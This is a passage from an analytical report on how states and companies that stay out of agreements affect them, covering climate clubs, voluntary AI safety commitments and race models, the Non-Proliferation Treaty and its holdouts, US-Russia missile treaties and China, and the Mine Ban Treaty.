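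One example is the United States deciding whether to join all the other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff on outsiders, it would gain $7 billion a year by staying out and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts, and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would instead lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, mostly from tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

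Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any price, and cooperation always collapsed even when the simulation started from the countries that had accepted binding targets at Kyoto. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or 3% were enough to secure all or nearly all of the possible gains. A price of $50 needed a tariff of about 5%. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at medium tariffs so few joined that the average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target.

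The penalty fails at high prices because the cost of joining rises sharply as the club demands more of its members, while the cost of staying out does not. A penalty that secures full membership in an undemanding agreement may therefore do little to raise membership in a demanding one.

The model leaves out retaliation, a large omission. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid outsiders to retaliate, and he warns that the scheme could endanger the world trading system. Barrett had raised several objections to trade penalties in climate treaties seven years earlier. Threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. A country that considers the agreement unfair may respond with a trade war. The penalties would also have to cover members, because otherwise a country could escape the tariff by joining and then ignoring its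 obligations. But members that expect to face penalties may weaken the terms until nobody can break them.

Trade threats can still move even a very powerful state if it has already accepted the rules behind them. Barrett describes how the United States kept its steel tariffs after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the European ones were due to start in December 2003. A state that has never joined an agreement has not accepted its rules in this way.

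### What an AI developer gains and loses by staying out

A developer that refuses a safety commitment saves the cost of testing and safeguards, but the time it saves may be worth more. If members delay a release to make it safer, the holdout can win their customers in the meantime. In the ten-actor model, outsiders benefit from the members' effort but take nothing from them. Competition therefore makes staying out more attractive to AI developers, and membership more expensive, than the ten-actor model implies.

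The holdout can also free-ride on the members' safety research, since developers publish some of their methods for controlling a model's behaviour or preventing its misuse. This may be welcome, because a holdout that adopts the methods becomes less dangerous. Published research may also make joining easier, as the CFC substitutes did. It helps less if the main burden of a commitment is delay, because published methods don't shorten the time a company would have to hold a model in reserve.

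How much a holdout loses by staying out depends largely on what others do. Governments and large customers could refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a safety standard, which would be the closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade ban. Nordhaus's results suggest that the threat of losing some contracts might persuade a company to publish a safety framework, which is a small burden, but not to hold back its best model, which could mean losing the lead.

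Enforcement would be difficult too. The members of the ozone treaty gave up on banning goods made with CFCs because they could not detect such goods, and a buyer would have similar trouble telling which AI model had helped to write a piece of software. A developer that releases open-weight models for free also has fewer sales to lose.

A penalty also brings in holdouts only if joining ends it. The ozone treaty met that condition because a country that accepted the limits regained its access to trade. If export controls on AI technology stayed in place whatever a holdout promised, they might slow it down but would give it no reason to join.

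### Can careful companies pull the others along?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that market forces can also reward care, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". By his account, many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

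If this is right, it weakens the free-riding prediction. In the standard model, an actor's only return on its own care is a small share of the common benefit. Suppose instead that staff and customers move towards whichever company takes more care than its rivals, and that this advantage is worth 2b for each unit of effort. Each of the ten actors then makes three units of effort instead of one, without any agreement. Each ends up with 25.5, the same as in the undemanding agreement that all ten would keep. No company gains staff on balance, because they all match one another, but the extra safety remains. A developer could therefore become more careful while staying outside every commitment, and its strategic weight would fall.

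The evidence for the size of this effect is weak. It comes from the head of a company that benefits from the argument, who doesn't count the practices that rivals copied, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits and customers can reward only what they see, and they notice a published policy more easily than a thorough test or a delayed release. Competition may therefore improve companies' documents faster than the safety of their models. The Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers have weakened key commitments suggests that companies also face strong pressure to weaken them.

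Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. He also accepts that the strategy contains a tension, because a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, acting carefully was not always the most profitable choice, even for the company that has promoted it most.

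The same essay proposes legislation, including required risk assessments and limits on the speed of development, which would be unnecessary if setting an example were enough. One of the proposed measures has already begun to spread. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. That is encouraging, but the accord is a form of government pressure, which works differently from competition for staff.

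Companies might also join for benefits that only members receive. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary intermediary that would pair AI developers to share computing power, data and some research findings. Companies would use it if its fee was less than both the value of the deal and the cost of finding a partner, drafting a contract and checking compliance themselves. The intermediary would spend the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It would also exclude any company caught arranging later deals without it.

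Sharing resources risks bringing powerful AI sooner. Kapelko would therefore set the fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration, which nobody can now measure with much confidence. The scheme also depends on research that improves safety without making models more capable. If too much of the funded work does both, arranging more deals won't solve the problem. The proposal is so far only mathematical, but its logic resembles that of the ozone fund, which gave reluctant countries something they wanted and could not get outside the agreement.

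### Simulated races with voluntary pledges

Another group of researchers has studied voluntary AI commitments with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best. They start from the race described in *To regulate or not* (2019). In its simplest form, two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step, while an unsafe one skips them and moves s times as fast but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

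When the race is short, the outcome depends on the size of that risk:

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, both developers do better on average by skipping the precautions, and they skip them.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe one.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), carelessness is so risky that careful developers win out without any rules.

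The middle zone, the only one that needs intervention, runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster when an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let the developers make a safety pledge before the race, which binds only if both make it. A rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that pledges and then cheats, but a developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty. In a simulated population of 100, open refusers took over when the risk was low, which the researchers count as a good result because precautions weren't worth taking. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers that pledged, kept their word and punished cheats took over instead. At higher risks, most developers took precautions without pledging.

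In these simulations, the freedom to refuse a pledge did no harm, and the pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in the zone where it was a problem. But punishment had to be effective. When punishers lost as much speed as the cheats they slowed down, some developers that pledged and cheated survived.

Han and colleagues explain that refusers lost ground in the middle zone because the developers that pledged took precautions only with partners that had also pledged. Against a refuser they skipped the precautions too, so the refuser gained no advantage over them. In the model this harms nobody else, because a disaster destroys only the careless developer's own gains. But most safety commitments exist because a disaster would hurt other people, and in that case a member that responds to a holdout by dropping its own precautions adds to the danger. The result therefore offers some reassurance about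 competitive pressure but very little about shared risk.

The number of developers and the links between them also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory (2022)* summarises later simulations in which a few developers had far more connections and influence than the rest. Private and common interests conflicted much less there than among equals, which reduced the need for regulation and fits Amodei's claim that a leading company can pull others along. But the study of pledges involves only two developers at a time, so a single refusal always voids the agreement. It does not show what happens when five developers keep a commitment and a sixth stays out.

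## What have the states outside nuclear treaties done to them?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Four states outside it now have nuclear weapons, and a black market that grew out of one of them sold bomb technology to three other countries. Yet the treaty has kept nearly all its members, and the wave of new nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s never came. The treaties that limited American and Russian missiles have fared worse. China was never part of them, and the United States gave China's absence as one of its reasons for letting them end.

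### The bargain and the states outside it

The NPT has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. As Gibbons (2021) explains, the five must not help spread nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to seek them or accept help in developing them. The other members also accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep their right to nuclear energy, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. Many governments thought this unfair from the start. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

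India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though South Sudan has no weapons programme. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives a total of 191 members, including North Korea, because the other members have never settled whether it left lawfully. Some lists therefore show four states outside the treaty and others show five.

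Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated the four outside arsenals as they stood in January 2026:

| State | Relation to the NPT | Warheads | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | 190 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | Stable, but accumulating material for more |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | Left in 2003 | 60 | Growing, with material for at least 30 more |

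These 510 warheads are about 5% of the world's 9,745 usable ones. The five members recognised as nuclear states own the rest, so in numbers alone the holdouts have added little to the arsenals the treaty already allowed.

But the number of warheads is a poor guide to how likely a country is to use one. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda still consider sudden escalation between the two countries a serious and lasting danger. If both had joined the treaty and complied with it, they could still have fought over Kashmir, but not with nuclear weapons.

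### The Khan network

Pakistan also did a great deal of damage as a supplier of nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. Khan took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also got drawings of a nuclear weapon.

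In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship called the *BBC China* and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme two months later. The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and took sole responsibility, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Many analysts doubt that Khan could have moved centrifuge equipment out of a guarded military programme without help from officers or officials.

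Khan's customers got very different results. Libya never came close to a weapon. Iran based its first generation of centrifuges on Khan's design and used them to build a large enrichment programme. North Korea could already make plutonium in its own reactor and used plutonium in its first test in 2006, so the centrifuges gave it a second route to the bomb. Khan's sales didn't supply anyone's first weapon, but they probably saved Iran and North Korea years of work.

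Pakistan's refusal to join only partly explains this. The know-how came from Pakistan, and membership would have put inspectors into Khan's enrichment plant and barred the country from exporting such equipment without safeguards. But Iran, Libya and North Korea were all members when they started buying. The network also used middlemen and workshops in other member states, including Malaysia, Switzerland and South Africa, and these workshops did much of the manufacturing.

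American officials concluded in the 1980s that China, then outside the NPT, had helped Pakistan design a weapon. The drawings found in Libya appear to have originated in China. A design could thus pass from one holdout to another and reach a treaty member decades later, after China itself had joined.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted a partial remedy that didn't depend on Pakistan's consent. It ordered every state, including those outside the NPT, to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

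### Did the neighbours follow?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There were four then and there are nine today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an assessment by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb but haven't.

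South Asia came closest to the chain reaction Kennedy feared. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and India tested a device in 1974. Pakistan had begun its own programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and the Indian test made it more urgent. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks. None of the three belonged to the NPT when it first tested, so the pressure on India and then Pakistan came from other non-members.

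Members of the NPT have responded differently to nuclear-armed states outside it. Egypt had fought several wars with Israel, but it ratified the treaty in 1981 and never built a bomb. South Korea and Japan have remained members without nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test. Israel's arsenal may have encouraged the secret programmes of Iraq, Libya and Syria, although Iraq was also worried about Iran. None of those programmes produced a weapon.

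CSIS notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who treat this withdrawal as proof that the treaty failed overlook its role in detection. Detection does give other governments time to act, but they did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

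Some of the restraint credited to the treaty may also be due to the United States. American promises of protection reduce South Korea's and Japan's need for nuclear weapons of their own. The political scientist Nicholas Miller credits American sanctions. The effect of sanctions is hard to study because a leader who expects them may never start a weapons programme, which leaves no case to examine. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, generally agreed that Miller had made a strong case. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman propose that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to restrain their own allies. CSIS finds their model convincing for the Cold War but points out that the treaty held for decades afterwards.

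These explanations are compatible, because a sanction is easier to organise if inspectors have found something that nearly every government has agreed to forbid. The explanations also suggest that holdouts put less pressure on members that have a powerful protector, which the treaty can't provide.

Some of the pressure on treaty members today comes from other members. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that Germany and several other European states want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. Russia's conduct and doubts about American protection explain this much better than anything India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea has done.

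### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Kennedy's forecast could have been wrong. Pessimists about the NPT, such as the political scientist Richard Betts, argue that states join because they don't want nuclear weapons, so the treaty is a result of restraint and not its cause. If they are right, comparing members with non-members will make even a useless treaty look effective.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure or to get nuclear technology, and inspections and the threat of punishment then held them back. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but leaving would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups. Researchers can't tell which group a country belongs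 to, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend that it doesn't.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 study. They compared country-years (one country in one year) that looked alike except that one country was a member of the NPT and the other wasn't. They matched them using an estimate of how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, along with other characteristics. If the matches are good, the two countries had similar motives for wanting or rejecting the bomb, so a difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from the treaty.

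In Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. They also found that membership reduced the chance of acquiring a weapon.

Their result is stronger than earlier findings. Of the 13 quantitative studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because few states have ever tried to build a bomb. Historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

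CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but not a final one. Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a state's secret wish for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their finding, but a smaller one could still mean that the treaty's true effect is well below their estimate.

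The method also treats each country as a separate case. If an Indian or Israeli bomb made a member more likely to start a programme, the members' 1.14% already includes some of the damage that holdouts caused. If the treaty made nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere, it may have restrained non-members too, and the gap between the two groups would understate its value. The study supports the view that the NPT was worth having while several important states were outside it, but we can't use it to estimate how much more the treaty would have achieved with all of them inside.

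If pessimists are right that the NPT has done little to restrain other states, the four armed outsiders have cancelled a larger share of the reductions it could have achieved. Suppose there would now be 20 nuclear powers without the treaty, and five if all four outsiders had joined and disarmed. There are nine today, so the four have cancelled 4 of a possible 15 reductions, or 27%. If only 12 states would have armed without the treaty, they have cancelled 4 of 7, or 57%. This rough calculation treats every nuclear power as equally dangerous, which they plainly aren't, but it does show that the treaty can't be mostly ineffective if the holdouts are also unimportant.

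### Why others came in late

Several important holdouts eventually joined, most of them in the 1990s. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons, but it dismantled them and joined in 1991, as the Soviet threat faded, Cuban troops left Angola and the government sought to end the country's isolation. Some observers also suspect that white leaders didn't want to hand a nuclear arsenal to a future black government. South Africa remains the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

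France and China, which joined in 1992, had to give up much less, because the treaty recognised them as nuclear-weapon states and let them keep their arsenals. France had refused to sign in 1968 but said it would behave as if it had. It didn't always do so. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, though it later backed out. By 1991 the Cold War was over, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons seem more urgent. China had long denounced the treaty as a superpower plot, but once France announced that it would join, China was about to become the only recognised nuclear power outside it. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

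Argentina and Brazil had kept the option of a bomb open largely because of each other. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, the two countries opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors in 1991. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995, when it was seeking closer ties with the United States, and Brazil followed in 1998. Both wanted easier access to foreign technology. By the time they joined, they had resolved most of the rivalry that made joining risky.

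In each case joining had become easier or staying out harder, although the treaty's terms had not changed. Joining would be harder for India, Pakistan and Israel. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, so all three would have to disarm to join, and each has an enemy it wants to deter. Ogilvie-White and Álvarez Valdé argue that persuading them would take not only disarmament by the Western nuclear powers but also transparency and cuts by Russia and China, and full compliance by Iran. The holdouts therefore refuse partly because of how the members behave.

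### A reward for staying out

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. From 1992 the group required most buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, which India would not do. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted India from that rule.

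India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Supporters of the deal argued that it brought more Indian reactors under safeguards than decades of exclusion had. They could also point out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been the source of a black market in nuclear technology.

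Critics replied that India could now keep its weapons and still get nuclear trade, one of the main benefits the treaty offers its members. The ozone treaty, by contrast, used trade to penalise outsiders that ignored its limits. Imported fuel for power stations lets India reserve more of its own scarce uranium for bombs. India had perhaps 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and has about 190 now. But Pakistan's arsenal has grown at a similar pace without any exemption, so it is hard to attribute much of India's increase to the deal.

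The clearest damage was to the rules themselves. Pakistan demanded equal treatment and has since blocked negotiations on a treaty to end production of bomb material, citing India's exemption among its complaints. China went on to sell Pakistan more reactors, despite objections that this broke the suppliers' rules. Resentment of the exemption made NPT members less willing to accept new obligations, but none left the treaty over it.

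### Israel and the failed conferences

Israel's absence has caused a longer dispute. In 1995 the members had to decide whether the NPT would continue beyond its first 25 years. Arab states went along with making it permanent as part of a package that included a call for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such a zone would require Israel to disarm. More than thirty years later the zone doesn't exist, and Arab governments can reasonably complain that they haven't received what they were promised.

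Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked it over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the two failures since then. In 2022 Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 the obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on blaming Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

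Israel therefore had a part in two of the three failures, though the 2026 dispute was mainly between two members. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that when the conference president proposed settling for a procedural agreement on improving the reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Members also failed to agree on criticising North Korea, the only state to have left the treaty and built a bomb. A paragraph about its programme was cut from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected.

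Despite their quarrels, the recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, which offended many of the states that had given up the bomb. Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, called the failure a blow to the NPT's central bargain, under which other states stay unarmed if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. On this account, the treaty's five nuclear powers threaten its legitimacy more than the holdouts do.

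The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Earlier failures give some reason to be less gloomy, since conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement and members have not left as a result. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, observes that members still express strong support for the treaty but have been weak in acting on it. A treaty can survive in that condition for a long time, but it becomes harder to repair, and the next review is not until 2031.

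### China and the ban on medium-range missiles

When two powers agree to nuclear limits, a third can build up its forces while the other two are constrained. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. China, which was not a party to the treaty, built a large force of such missiles, most with conventional warheads. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

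China can't fairly be called a holdout from the original agreement, which was never meant to include it. But in 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to help make the ban global, and China did not take up the idea. From then on, China fits the definition of a holdout reasonably well, although the global treaty existed only as a proposal.

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. Its stated reason was that Russia had developed and deployed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. NATO allies supported the charge, and Russia denied it. The final American ultimatum, in December 2018, demanded only that Russia return to compliance, so a change in China's position would not have met it. However, President Donald Trump had complained publicly that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The day after the withdrawal, the American defence secretary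 said he wanted to place new ground-launched missiles in Asia.

The timing suggests that China's absence from the INF Treaty was a reason not to rescue an agreement that Russia had already damaged. President Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty, even though China already had its missiles. Russia's deployment and a new American government came afterwards. China's absence also put the United States at only a limited disadvantage, because the treaty never stopped it from putting medium-range missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft.

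### China and the end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed one extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration delayed that extension while it tried to bring China into a wider agreement. President Joe Biden extended the treaty in 2021 without China, and it expired in February 2026.

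The treaty did not allow another extension, so China's absence could not have caused the expiry, but it did affect what came next. President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one more year. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* recounts that Trump declined and said he would seek a wider format that included China.

Other problems would have made a successor to New START difficult in any case. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the suspension ended inspections and data exchanges. A promise to keep to the limits would not have restored them. The United States had long wanted to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out, and Russia wanted limits on American missile defences. China was also absent in 2021, when the United States agreed to extend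 the treaty for five years, so its absence alone can't explain the refusal in 2026. By then the United States had a different president, and China's arsenal had grown from around 350 warheads to around 620.

China says it has no reason to join. At the 2026 review conference, its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of trying to pass its "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament on to others. He has a case, given the sizes of the stockpiles. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, and their totals imply roughly 3,700 for the United States. They think China may have deployed only 34 of its warheads, or even fewer, and keeps nearly all the rest in storage. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the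 United States has now.

On these figures, the United States and Russia had room to cut without China. In 2013 Obama proposed reducing deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, which would have left each side with a little over 1,000, still well above China's entire stockpile today. An agreement between them could also have covered about 83% of the world's usable warheads, whereas China has about 6%.

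The opposing view is that the United States has to deter Russia and China at once. If the two could act together, an American planner might compare American forces with their combined arsenals. China's new missile silos make the problem worse for a planner who wants to be able to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, because every silo is another target. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But a country that needs only enough surviving warheads to make an attack suicidal doesn't have to match its rivals' combined total. How much China's absence matters therefore depends a good deal on what the United States wants its weapons to do.

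The competitive pressure is real even if the military argument for it is weak. SIPRI reports that advocates of a larger American arsenal cite China's deployments when they call for putting more warheads on existing missiles and returning empty launchers to service. China has about 6% of usable warheads, but its deployments are now used to argue for loosening limits on the two states that own most of them. Russia's conduct and American politics made that argument easier to win.

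The United States still says it wants to bring China into nuclear arms control. Höller (2026), in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, reported that the administration surprised many observers by pushing for talks on nuclear reductions in Shenzhen in November, though the prospects were poor. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists China's smaller arsenal among its reasons for resisting. As a more modest next step, China, Russia and the United States are to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), which they could do without agreeing to cut their arsenals.

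## Can a weapons ban work without the largest military powers?

The nuclear treaties gave the great powers a special place from the start. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went ahead without several of them. It banned antipersonnel mines completely, in the hope that the ban would change the behaviour of the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan even though they all refused to join. For about twenty years it seemed to work. Trade in the mines almost stopped, and most of the large holdouts rarely laid any. Since 2022, however, Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine, the United States has supplied Ukraine with mines, and five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty.

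### A treaty that nobody could veto

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips a wire, and it can kill a farmer decades after the army that laid it has left. In the mid-1990s, countries usually negotiated limits on such weapons under a UN convention that required consensus. The countries that used mines most could block any serious restriction, so the talks produced only modest ones.

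Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada got round this. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. Canada then worked with small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, states could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote.

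The United States took part in the Oslo negotiations but asked for changes. It wanted to keep its mines in South Korea, exempt those that protect antitank mines from enemy engineers, delay some obligations for up to nine years, and be able to withdraw when its supreme national interests were at stake. The other delegations rejected its main demands, and President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the treaty, which 122 countries signed in December.

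Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they can't attach reservations to the treaty.

An exception for Korea would have made it hard to refuse others. India and Pakistan could have asked for one on their common border, and Finland for one on its border with Russia, until the ban applied mainly where nobody wanted mines. A total ban is also easier to police without inspectors, because any newly laid mine is evidence of a violation. And the campaigners wanted people to see the mine as a shameful weapon, which is difficult if some respectable governments are allowed to use it.

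The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because the negotiators rejected its terms. Had they accepted those terms and the United States joined, the treaty would have forbidden it to send mines to Ukraine in 2024. But the terms included a clause allowing withdrawal in an emergency, which would have let Ukraine withdraw lawfully as soon as Russia invaded, so it isn't clear that the looser treaty would have held up any better.

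### How a ban might affect those who reject it

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how such a rule can spread. They define a norm as a shared standard of proper behaviour and divide its life cycle into three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough do, the norm passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments follow because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, and officials and soldiers follow it without much debate.

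Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. They counted about 60 supporters of a mine ban by May 1997, close to a third, and the rush of signatures came that December. They also thought that support from "critical states" mattered, though not every critical state had to agree. A critical state is one whose refusal would compromise the norm's purpose, such as a country that makes or uses a lot of mines. Britain and France, both producers, backed the ban in mid-1997.

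The life cycle doesn't explain what happens to a critical state after it refuses to join and becomes a holdout with high strategic weight. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines that question through the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. Bower argues that a clear rule with a large membership changes the conditions in which even a great power has to act. A great power outside the mine treaty can lay mines without breaking any promise, but it has to justify them to allies that have given them up and to its own press and legislators. It may then find it easier to limit its use of mines, or to adopt parts of the ban as national policy, while still denying that the treaty binds it.

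If countries outside the treaty use fewer mines in peacetime, that does not show that the treaty influences them, because they may be giving up only what they no longer need. A better test is what they do when mines become useful to them again.

### Mines since 1997

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which pressed for the ban, also publishes the main annual record of mine use, *Landmine Monitor*. Most of the recent figures below come from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The latest casualty figure comes from the Associated Press's report on the 2026 edition.

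| Measure | Around the time of the treaty | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that make mines | More than 50 had done so | 12 have not ruled it out, and 4 of them appear active |
| Mines stockpiled by non-members | About 160 million | Probably under 50 million |
| Governments laying mines | About a dozen | 5, of which 4 are non-members |
| Recorded casualties in a year | About 9,000 | 6,929 |

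The trade figures are the most impressive. Between 1999 and late 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines did not conclusively document any transfer of antipersonnel mines between states. Nine countries outside the treaty, including all five large holdouts, had announced formal export moratoria. The record may be incomplete. Iran says it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but mine clearers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000.

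Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making mines without joining the treaty. Far fewer governments lay mines, too. By 2007 the campaign could confirm new use by only two, Myanmar and Russia. In 2024 and 2025 the list was back up to four governments outside the treaty (Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea), plus one member, Ukraine.

The fall in stockpiles outside the treaty is less certain than it looks. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China put its stock at "less than" five million, and nobody outside China knows how it arrived at that figure. If the earlier total of 160 million included the 110 million for China, that one revision accounts for nearly the whole decline.

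Destruction by members is better documented. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, while non-members keep about 45 million, including Russia's 26.5 million. Ukraine and Greece, both members, have another 3.6 million that they should have destroyed years ago. If the treaty's only aim were to eliminate stockpiles, Russia's absence would forfeit about a quarter of the possible benefit. That share rises to about 35% if members would have scrapped half of their 55 million mines even without the treaty. Both figures count stockpiled mines, which hurt nobody while they stay in storage. Russia's share would be far greater if the measure were mines laid by governments in recent years.

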